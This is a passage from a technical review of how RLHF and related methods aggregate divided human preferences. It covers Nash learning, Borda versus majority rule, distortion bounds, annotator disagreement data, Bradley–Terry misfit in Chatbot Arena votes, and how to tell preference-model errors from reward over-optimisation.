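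Near-duplicates are a subtler problem, because a near-copy can change the lottery although an exact copy cannot. In the Paris example, suppose the pool gains a second food description, which 51% of annotators prefer to the original. If both food descriptions do equally well against romance and art, the new one takes all of food's 40%, and the model loses only some variety of wording. If they do not, the shares of all three topics could change.

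A model that follows the lottery gives different answers to the same question on different occasions, which is a further drawback for some prompts and a benefit for others. For the three annotators, always writing A gives one person their favourite, one their second choice and one their last. The lottery gives each of them their favourite a third of the time. On average, one person gets their favourite either way, but with the lottery no one always gets their last choice. This seems fair for a question about taste, but a person who asks a factual or medical question twice may get two incompatible answers.

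Nash learning does not always preserve minority views, either. If one response beats every other with 51% of the vote, Nash learning without a penalty gives it all the probability, as does unpenalised RLHF if the reward model scores that response highest. Liu and colleagues describe mixed outputs as protecting minorities, and prove that under the Luce model the chance that any response beats all the others shrinks towards zero as responses are added. With three annotators, this chance falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, and it falls somewhat faster with larger panels. Like the theorem on cycles, this result is limited to the majorities of a small panel. If the responses have different Luce weights, one response beats all the others in the whole population, and Nash learning would give it all the probability if the preference model learned the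 population's shares.

There is also a worst-case guarantee for annotators' average satisfaction, but its assumptions are separate from those about cycles.

### Markov chains and risk-sensitive games

Koriyama and Liang propose replacing the game with a chain of revisions. Their method starts with an answer x from the base policy and draws a new answer y with probability proportional to

base probability of y × exp(U(x, y))

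where U(x, y) is larger when more people prefer y to x. It then revises y in the same way, and so on. After many revisions, the probability of each answer settles down to a fixed value, and these values define the trained model. If the preferences come from a single score per response, with no cyclic part, this chain, Nash learning and RLHF all give the same model.

When the cyclic part is small, the chain and Nash learning give nearly the same result. Their first step is close to RLHF, with each response's reward equal to its average advantage over the base policy's answers, and the second step adds the main correction for cycles. Later steps change little, so Koriyama and Liang suggest that two rounds of training could capture most of the benefit. They checked the approximation in a simulation with mostly consistent preferences among 20 responses, the case where the theory predicts close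 agreement.

Another argument for the chain is that it suits a user who keeps asking for another answer. With the three annotators and a base policy that gives each answer equal probability, a user who samples from Nash learning's mixture needs three answers on average to see their favourite, because answers often repeat. With a very strong tilt, the chain moves from each answer to the one that beats it and visits all three before repeating any, so the user needs two on average. But showing the three answers in random order without repeats would also take two on average, so this is weak support for using preferences to guide the revisions.

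The chain replaces Nash learning's repeated optimisation with a model that can take an existing answer and write one that people prefer to it. Developers would have to build this conditional model only once, but its quality would limit how good the chain's answers could be.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) keeps the game used in Nash learning but changes the payoff. Nash learning maximises an average win rate, which can hide serious failures. Suppose an opponent writes two kinds of answer equally often. One response wins 55% of the time against each kind, while another wins 95% against one kind and 15% against the other, so both average 55%. The paper replaces this average with a measure of risk from mathematical finance, such as the average over the worst half of cases. By that measure, the first response still scores 55%, but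 the second scores 15%.

Making the players risk-averse could have doubled the computation needed for training, because one player's gain is then generally no longer the other's loss, and the usual argument for training a single model fails. The team proves that self-play with one model still finds the equilibrium for a broad class of risk measures. A small sample gives a biased estimate of risk, so they add a second, faster-moving estimate that tracks and corrects the bias. They report that the risk-adjusted models' win rates did not drop by a statistically significant amount and that their safety win rates improved.

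Risk aversion does not resolve a symmetric cycle. Against an equal mixture of A, B and C, each response has the same set of win rates, 33%, 50% and 67%, so any measure of risk gives them the same score and the mixture stays at a third each. The framework can also apply risk aversion across annotators instead of opponents. It would then give lower scores to responses that annotators disagree about, much as scoring by a low quantile does in distributional preference learning, and could favour a response that most annotators like less.

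## Is the learned reward wrong whenever it overrules the majority?

Overruling the majority is an error only if the reward is supposed to follow majorities. Someone might defend a score that overrules 60% of annotators on the grounds that the other 40% care much more, or that nearly everyone finds the response it favours acceptable.

In the colour example, three of the five people prefer blue to red, but the fitted reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose red. A developer can defend ranking red first, but the prediction is wrong whichever colour should rank first.

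### Four standards

The case for the direct majority is that it uses people's answers to the exact question at issue. If a model has to write either red or blue, what people think of green shouldn't matter. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. The main weakness of majority rule is that a majority who barely care can outvote a minority with a lot at stake.

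The fitted reward follows the Borda score, which favours broadly acceptable responses. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no group of annotators strongly objects to. For example, all five people rank red first or second, while two of them rank blue last.

The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), arguing that Arrow's condition is too strict because it stops a voting rule from using any sign of how strongly people feel. Under his weaker condition, the group's ranking of red and blue may also depend on how many options each person places between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several standard requirements. Two of the five people rank red above blue with green in between, so each counts as two steps in red's favour. The other three put blue directly above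 red, so each counts as one step in blue's favour. Red wins by four steps to three.

This argument is weaker for language models than for elections, where the list of candidates is fixed. In RLHF, the base policy supplies the options, so ten paraphrases that happen to rank between two responses would add ten steps to the gap separating them. Critics of Borda also object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

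Supporters of total benefit would add up how much each response is worth to each person. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) calls this utilitarian approach justified under widely accepted axioms. The best-known argument of this kind is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the group as a whole rank gambles consistently, and the group is indifferent whenever every person is, the group must be ranking by a weighted sum of people's values. But adding up values requires measuring them on a common scale, and a total can hide how unequally the benefit is distributed.

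Unanimity requires only that the reward never rank a response below one that everybody likes less. The other three standards all imply unanimity, so a reward that violates it, as the best-fitting linear reward can, violates all four. But unanimity is a weak standard. In the colour example, it requires red to rank above green but doesn't determine whether red or blue should come first.

### The same comparisons, different totals

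Suppose each person values their favourite colour at 1 and their least favourite at 0. The two people who like red best value red at 1 and blue at 0. The three who like blue best value blue at 1, so blue's total is 3, while red's total depends on how much these three value it.

If they value red at 0.9, red's total is 2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7. If they value it at 0.1, red's total is 2.3. Red has the higher total whenever they value it above one third, but each person's ranking and every comparison they would make are the same in both cases.

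| Standard | Blue supporters value red at 0.9 | Blue supporters value red at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Blue | Blue |
| Borda, equal pool | Red | Red |
| Total value | Red, 4.7 to 3 | Blue, 3 to 2.3 |
| Product of values | Red | Red |

The last row multiplies people's values instead of adding them. Economists call the result Nash welfare, which is a separate idea from Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues use it as an example of a more egalitarian standard. Red scores higher than blue on it here because blue is worth nothing to two people.

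With an equal pool, using the Borda count amounts to guessing that each person's middle option is worth 0.5 to them. The totals would then be 3.5 for red and 3 for blue, half the 7 and 6 comparisons they win. The guess is reasonable if nothing else is known, but the comparisons can't confirm it.

### Why inconsistent choices do not solve the problem

People are not perfectly consistent, which might seem to help. Someone who barely prefers y will sometimes choose y', while someone who strongly prefers y almost never will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model by giving each person a separate Bradley–Terry formula:

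P(person chooses y over y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (u(y) − u(y'))))

Here u is the value of a response to that person, between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably their choices follow their values. At η = 5, a person who values y at 1 and y' at 0 chooses y 99.3% of the time. If the gap is 0.1, they choose y 62% of the time.

A developer could work out the gap by asking one person the same question many times. But developers often have only one comparison per person, or don't know which comparisons came from the same person. They then observe only the average over everyone, and different populations can produce the same average.

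For example, suppose η is 5 and everyone in one population values y 0.08 above y'. Each person chooses y 60% of the time. In another population, 70% of people value y 0.35 above y', and the other 30% value y' 1 above y. The larger group chooses y about 85% of the time and the smaller group less than 1% of the time, so y again gets 60% of the choices. But this population values y' more on average, by about 0.05.

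The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. At η = 5, raising a person's gap from 0.1 to 0.2 makes them 11 percentage points more likely to choose y, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.4 points. Strong preferences therefore count for too little in the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that choices can identify the better response reliably only if the probability rises linearly with the gap.

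### How much benefit can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average value / average value under the trained model

These distortion results are for the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people could get only half the benefit possible.

Let D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is close to η/2 when η is large. They proved three results for training without a KL limit:

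- With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible responses.
- Nash learning, which trains on win rates instead of scores, achieves D.
- Bradley–Terry reward learning has a distortion of at most D², and its worst case is at least about η when η is large. It therefore lies between order η and order η².

| η | Choices of a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry learning |
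|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices lead to larger losses because a person who always chooses the response they prefer gives the same answer whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. Their choices therefore don't show how strong the preference is.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses an example in which a minority has strong preferences. At η = 5, suppose 20% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. People then split about evenly on every pair, so no method can tell a from the rest. The average value of a is 0.2 and that of each other response is 0.08, so a model that can't find a gives people about 40% of the value it could.

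These are worst cases, so they don't show which method does better for a given population. In the colour example, Nash learning without a penalty always produces blue, and hard optimisation of the fitted reward produces red. Reward learning gives more total benefit if blue's supporters value red at 0.9, and Nash learning gives more if they value it at 0.1.

### Comparison pools that differ from the base policy

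Gölz and colleagues found that when training can move the model only a limited distance from the base policy, reward learning's distortion can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning's guarantee stays at D. This exponential growth can happen only if the responses in the comparison pool are very different from those the base policy writes.

Suppose η is 10, and 99.98% of people value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The other 0.02% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. On average, a is then worth 500 times as much as b, and people choose a over b 73% of the time. But suppose c makes up 99.999% of the comparison pool, and a and b share the rest. Almost everything the reward model learns about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Because the minority reliably chooses b over c, b wins 0.025% of these comparisons and a wins 0.022%, so the reward model scores b higher than a.

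If the base policy mostly writes a and b, and writes c so rarely that the KL limit rules it out, training moves nearly all the probability to b. The majority and the total both favour a here, so neither standard justifies favouring b over a.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They analyse reward learning with capped scores, and let B be an upper bound on how much the natural logarithm of a response's probability differs between the comparison pool and the base policy. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to η × B, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. In the example above, a and b are about 100,000 times as common under the base policy as in the pool, so B would have to be at least 11.5. Developers who draw their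 comparisons from the model they are about to train can therefore expect to avoid the worst losses.

### What richer data would add

The identification problem arises because each person gives only one anonymous choice, so developers could reduce it by collecting slightly more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues summarise two studies which find that, for linear models and under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then optimise total benefit, a more egalitarian standard or something else.

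Asking each person for a second comparison can distinguish the two populations in which 60% chose y, even if the shares for each pair are the same in both. Suppose the second pair differs in the same way as the first, and each person's two answers are independent apart from their values. In the population where everyone slightly prefers y, 52% of people would give matching answers, compared with 82% in the divided population.

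Methods benefit from that link only if they use it. Gölz and colleagues proved that, even with two or more comparisons per person, the limit D still holds for any rule that gives at most an equal share of probability to a response that loses to all the others. This includes Bradley–Terry learning and Nash learning, since neither uses who made which comparison.

Annotators could instead choose the best of three responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, this gives almost complete identification in one model of hidden values, under some conditions. These choices show which responses compete for the same supporters, because similar responses split the vote. But they help only if developers fit a model that allows for similarity, since the ordinary logit model can reverse the majority's preference when the vote is split.

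A developer could also record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which represents accumulating evidence as a noisy path. The path drifts towards the preferred response at a speed equal to the gap in value between the two responses, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary at distance b on either side of its starting point. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce fast answers. Without the times, the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

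To estimate the average gap, the method counts each choice as +1 or −1, weights it by response time, and averages the results. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3.0 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after 1 unit. Quick, confident choices therefore count more, which corrects for the flattening of the logistic curve. The team proved that this average is correct for any mix of preferences, even with one choice per person, and that the boundary can be estimated from the response times if everyone shares the same one.

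In tests on synthetic data and on people's choices between rewards at different times, the estimates matched those of a method that already knew the boundary. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error. Choices between two long chatbot answers are harder to handle because people spend much of the time reading. The paper describes an adjustment for time spent on anything other than deciding, but standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times. Speed may also be a poor measure of benefit, since a student who needs to know about a grant might decide no faster than one who finds the subject slightly dull.

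### Serving people differently

Developers would not have to choose between majorities and totals if they could give people different answers. Giving each of the five people their favourite colour produces a total of 5, whatever blue's supporters think of red.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. Their method needs one comparison per user and guarantees a distortion close to D for every group at once. The guarantee approaches 1, a perfect score, for a group whose members share a favourite response that the model is free to write. In a test with comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If the groups don't predict what people want,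 no method can guarantee better than D.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids predefined groups by learning several reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that favour one response equals the share of annotators who favour it. In the colour example, an ensemble matches all three shares exactly if one reward model, with weight 0.4, ranks red above green above blue, and another, with weight 0.6, ranks blue above red above green.

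They proved that, however many annotators there are, the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt when every share is known. They therefore add one reward at a time, training each on the errors left by the existing ones and then adjusting the weights. They also proved that removing rewards that represent extreme views need not harm calibration much.

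The experiments started from Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and used four datasets with several judgements per pair, made by people in three datasets and by models in the fourth. The share of annotators on the majority side averaged between 63% and 84%. On prompts held out from training, two to four rewards were enough to get below the lowest error any single reward could reach, and the gains tapered off at about six.

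That comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because the team counts a single reward as predicting that everyone chooses the higher-scoring response, which is always partly wrong when annotators disagree. For the colours, the best single reward has an average squared error of 0.107. The shares predicted by the fitted Bradley–Terry scores have an error of 0.031, although those scores rank red and blue in the opposite order to the majority. The team chose to measure order because training responds largely to the order of the scores. The rewards in each ensemble ranked new responses differently from one another, but the team did not train a separate language model on each reward.

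A developer could use the ensemble to show several answers, let users choose the model that suits them, or pick a reward at random according to the weights. For the colours, random picking would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%. The team warns that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of these. It also keeps the ensemble small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's existing views.

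Matching how annotators split on every pair also leaves some facts about the population unknown. Suppose half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B first. Every pair also splits evenly if equal numbers of annotators hold each of the six possible rankings, but then a third of them rank B first. An ensemble of rewards calibrated to the pairs could fit either population, so a developer who picks a reward from it at random might give B a third of the time to people who never rank it first. Asking annotators to choose their favourite of all three responses would distinguish the two populations.

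## How often does this happen with real annotators and in real training?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the reward model behind a working chatbot ranks responses against the majority of its annotators. Most of the evidence for such reversals comes from proofs, or from experiments in which researchers chose the preferences themselves. Studies of real people have found plenty of disagreement and some preferences that don't fit the models' assumptions, but very few measured reversals.

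### Which results involve people?

| Where the preferences come from | Reversals found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions in a proof | Scores fitted to slates, to pairs or to a few fixed features can contradict majorities | Whether people's preferences have the required pattern |
| Numbers that researchers chose | Adding green made RLHF switch from blue to red in the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues | The same |
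| A language model playing annotators | The Oppenheimer question of Xu and colleagues, and the descriptions of Paris | Whether people divide as neatly as a model following two or three instructions |
| People | A linear reward fitted to rankings of Habermas Machine statements | Whether a neural reward model makes the same errors on new responses |

The Habermas Machine result comes closest to a measured rate. The linear reward reversed about 23% of non-unanimous majorities, but in a group of five, one changed vote can be enough to flip the majority.

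The sycophancy study by Shapira and colleagues did not compare reward models' scores with what most people chose. None of these studies traces an error from people's choices, through a fitted reward model, to the answers of a language model trained on that reward model.

### How often do annotators disagree?

Most of the constructed reversals need annotators who disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such disagreement is, using the individual judgements behind two datasets that previously had only one combined label per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of 10,000 pairs and marked whether they preferred one slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the difference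 between the scores as the preference.

Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

Three of the researchers then classified 50 disagreements from each dataset. The table gives the most common of their ten causes.

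| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Length is the most common cause, and differing tastes in length alone cannot produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But disagreements have 1.6 causes on average, since the percentages for the ten causes add up to about 160% in each dataset. The data cannot show whether cycles occur, because each item has only two responses to a prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

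The majority view can also depend on which annotators count as reliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change may come from removing people with distinctive views, since the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions.

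People may also fail to notice when someone changes their recorded choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had picked for the other one. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had not picked. If people hold some judgements of chatbot answers just as weakly, a score that contradicts the recorded majority may not contradict any settled preference.

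### How do reward models score pairs that divide people?

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels predicted on average that 79% of people would choose the response it scored higher. Training on every label lowered this to 67%. On pairs where most annotators reported a tie, the average was 66% with majority labels and 58% with every label.

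Both models predicted preferences about as strong on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where the annotators agreed. Another reward model, fitted to the 1–5 scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

A small gap between scores therefore did not help identify the pairs annotators disagreed on. Given one random pair that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, a useful reward model should usually give the first pair the smaller gap. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The Bradley–Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, and two larger public reward models were right 49% and 40% of the time.

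The Bradley–Terry formula can represent an even split exactly, by giving both responses equal scores, so it does not cause this failure by itself. But the network has to predict from the text alone that people will split. When it fails, strong optimisation produces an answer that suits one side, although there is no clear majority that the score contradicts.

The team also trained a version of distributional preference learning on every label, including ties and the strength of each preference. It identified divided pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. But it predicted individual annotators' choices only about as accurately as a single score did, with 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2.

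### Does the Bradley–Terry model fit human votes?

To test the Bradley-Terry model, researchers need at least three responses to the same prompt and a reliable preference share for each pair. Reward-model datasets rarely include both. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers typically compare each response only once, so a dataset with N responses has N/2 comparisons. Developers can still train a reward model on such data, but researchers can't use the data to check whether the Bradley-Terry formula holds.

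Chatbot Arena provides much denser data. On this public website, people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Its operators fit one Bradley–Terry score to each language model, not to each response.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this fit on 1.8 million votes. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

P(i over j) = σ(k × (score of i − score of j))

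They set k to 1 for unrelated language models and estimated it for related ones. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A value of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% majority into 76%. In one pair of different sizes, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%.

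People therefore separate similar models more sharply than the scores predict, probably because similar answers differ in only a few details, which voters can compare directly. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The multiplier for two versions of one model falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the researchers count every tie.

A reward model can score the less preferred of two answers higher even if all annotators agree about quality, because similar answers are easier to compare. Suppose answer B is a copy of answer C with a glaring mistake removed, and answer A, written quite differently, is better than both. 90% of people choose B over C because the mistake is easy to see. A is harder to compare with the others, so 55% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if each pair is compared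 equally often, B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 57.5%, so the fitted reward model scores B 0.29 above A. It predicts that 57% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that a reversal of this kind can happen when annotators have limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value times a multiplier for how easily annotators can detect it, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. If the multiplier is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, the log-odds of A over B and B over C generally no longer add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example, the first two are 0.20 and 2.20, but the third is 0.41 instead of 2.40.

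Xing checked whether log-odds add up in Chatbot Arena votes and found larger discrepancies than sampling noise would produce, so no set of scores can match those votes exactly. The majorities could still be free of cycles, as in the example, where the log-odds fail to add up but the majorities rank A, B and C consistently.

Xing and Bakshi's team explain the misfit differently. Limited attention would probably make similar answers harder to tell apart, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite among related models. They note that voters with different tastes could also produce their result, and that Arena votes are not enough to tell this explanation apart from an effect of similarity on each vote.

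On Arena votes held out from the fit, ordinary scores make the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Adding four to six parameters roughly halves this error but barely changes the order of the leaderboard. Much more general models, which allow A to usually beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, predict held-out votes almost no better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a model of this kind for RLHF because human choices may be intransitive, but the Arena result is evidence against expecting a large gain from that change alone.

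Bakshi and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to reward models. An Arena score averages a language model's performance over many prompts, which could hide larger errors on single prompts. A reward model also learns from a mix of pairs, some with both answers from one language model and some with answers from two. The formula may need a different multiplier for each kind of pair, but nobody seems to have tested this.

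### Does any misfit multiply the data needed?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), Guo makes a much stronger claim about how many comparisons are needed to rank n responses. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two true scores, and γ the largest error in a preference share predicted by the best Bradley–Terry scores. If γ is zero, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n × log n / Δ². For any γ above zero, Guo claims that it grows at least in proportion to n²/γ². In tests with γ set to 1%, the number rose from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 responses and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500.

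The theorem describes a worst case, in which an adversary chooses how people depart from the formula so that most comparisons provide no information about the two responses whose order is in doubt. Real annotators have no reason to depart from it in the most damaging way. The proof also assumes that developers pick pairs at random, and Guo notes that choosing pairs cleverly could recover the lower rate.

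The bound also does not seem to hold as stated for every γ. Its formula implies that a misfit of 1% requires a hundred times as much data as a misfit of 10%. But an adversary allowed 10% could choose to use only 1%, so allowing a larger misfit cannot reduce the data required.

Guo estimates γ for real annotators at 6% to 14% from how often they disagree, but disagreement does not measure misfit, since a score gap can match a 70/30 split exactly. A reward model also does not have to rank every response separately. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preference shares approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and true scores change smoothly with the features of the text. The proof does not cover misfit, but it shows that the number of responses is a poor guide to how much data a reward model needs.

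Guo also concludes that misfit harms DPO more than a separate reward model. The proof assumes that the reward network can represent a nearly correct reward. But fitting need not find that reward, because a different reward can fit the choices better. With enough data and capacity, DPO reaches the same fit as the reward model.

### Are language models more consistent annotators?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used seven open models to test whether a single language model used as an annotator also breaks the formula. It might be expected to do so less often than a group of annotators, who can disagree with each other.

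Chawla and colleagues' test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If 70% of choices favour y over y' and 60% favour y' over y'', then at least 70% must favour y over y''. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, as Manuela Cattelan notes in the statistical review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). In the test, each model compared 50 jokes, 50 people in a runaway-car dilemma, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with four wordings of the question and both orders of the options.

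The models violated the condition more than a single ordering with random noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The team then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, in which each choice comes from one of several orderings. On held-out comparisons, the mixture predicted choices better than a single ordering for the car dilemma and half-lives, but helped little or not at all for jokes and populations. One language model can therefore behave like a population with several opinions, and a reward model fitted to its labels can make the Borda error. The researchers acknowledge, however, that correlated noise could produce the same pattern.

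They also fitted the mixture to existing human answers to the car dilemma. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favoured people of high status. This is evidence that people's preferences can combine opposed orderings, but the car dilemma is a moral question with very different stakes from choosing between chatbot answers.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve language models made almost perfectly transitive choices between investments, each described by an expected return and a measure of risk. Options described by two numbers are probably easier to rank consistently than people or jokes. But the same models did poorly on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding a third investment that was clearly worse changed how strongly they preferred one of the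 original two, though it rarely changed which one they preferred.

Tests with longer text give mixed results. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the rate of intransitive choices was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document, 30% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, more than the 25% expected from random choices. But removing the cycles hardly changed the overall ranking of the summarisation systems.

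According to *ELSPR* (2025), cycles seem most likely when a judge can barely tell the responses apart or when the responses have different kinds of strengths. Developers often have responses that are hard to tell apart because they sample several from one language model.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested IIA directly by having language models choose among three answers. When the team pooled choices over all prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from the original and moved the log-odds between the original and the other answer by 0.10. A perfect duplicate that took half of the original's votes would move them by ln 2, or 0.69. For a single prompt the effect was even smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. Vote-splitting therefore occurred, but it was much weaker than in the constructed cases.

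A language model's labels can also differ from people's for reasons unrelated to the formula. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs that divided people (74%) as in pairs on which they agreed (73%). When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly would still predict a clear preference where people are divided.

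### What do developers collect?

Lambert observed that open datasets and published recipes mostly use pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the standard way to combine several annotators' labels, and the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested two large public reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B uses the Bradley–Terry loss, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward uses that loss and is also fitted to numerical ratings.

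The Bradley–Terry formula is also common among methods without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi list seven published training methods, and four of them use it, including ordinary RLHF and DPO. The others use a squared loss, an odds ratio or separate "good" and "bad" labels for single responses. Companies may use different methods in their own products.

Xu and colleagues concede that the IIA flaw "is not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train on its scores. Their theory supports this, since votes cannot split within a pair. Bakshi and colleagues also measured a small shift among model judges, which suggests that near-duplicates often take fewer votes from each other than the theory assumes.

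The concession covers only vote-splitting within a slate. The Borda error can occur with pairs, and nobody has measured how often it does among real responses to the same prompt. Majority labels remove some of these errors, but HelpSteer2's panels of three to five would often fail to identify the majority preference when the majority is narrow. The concession would also stop applying if developers collected one choice from a longer list, as a chatbot could by showing users several answers at once.

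### How can developers distinguish this from over-optimisation?

Training can also make answers worse when the reward model's assumptions about how people choose are correct. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern, in which the trained model's score from the reward model keeps rising as it moves further from the base policy, but the true quality of its answers rises and then falls.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of people to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on its labels. Quality later fell because optimisation exploited errors that the smaller models made after learning from limited data. Cycles and differences between annotators could not have caused the fall, since one scoring model produced every label and a single score per response could therefore reproduce all the preferences.

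Later work has linked such errors to the range of answers the data covers. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary of a result by Song and colleagues, methods that learn only from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need comparisons covering every kind of answer the model might write, while methods that generate new answers during training need comparisons covering only the kinds that the best model would write.

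A false model of choice can produce the same fall in quality, as when wrong scores cut the popular type's share from 80% to 1%. A developer who sees quality fall under harder optimisation cannot tell from this alone which problem caused it, but four other measurements can help.

| Measurement | If limited data is the cause | If the model of choice is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with large majorities on answers from the base policy, before training | Few reversals | Reversals already present |
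| Refit with many more comparisons of the same kind | Reversals fade | Reversals remain |
| Fit several reward models to separate samples of comparisons | They often disagree about the wrongly ranked pairs | They tend to make the same errors |
| Check whether log-odds add up across three answers to one prompt | They do, apart from sampling noise | They do not |

Over-optimisation cannot explain the reversal in the Oppenheimer experiment, because Xu and colleagues did not train a language model on the scores. No comparable experiment seems to exist with pairs judged by people.

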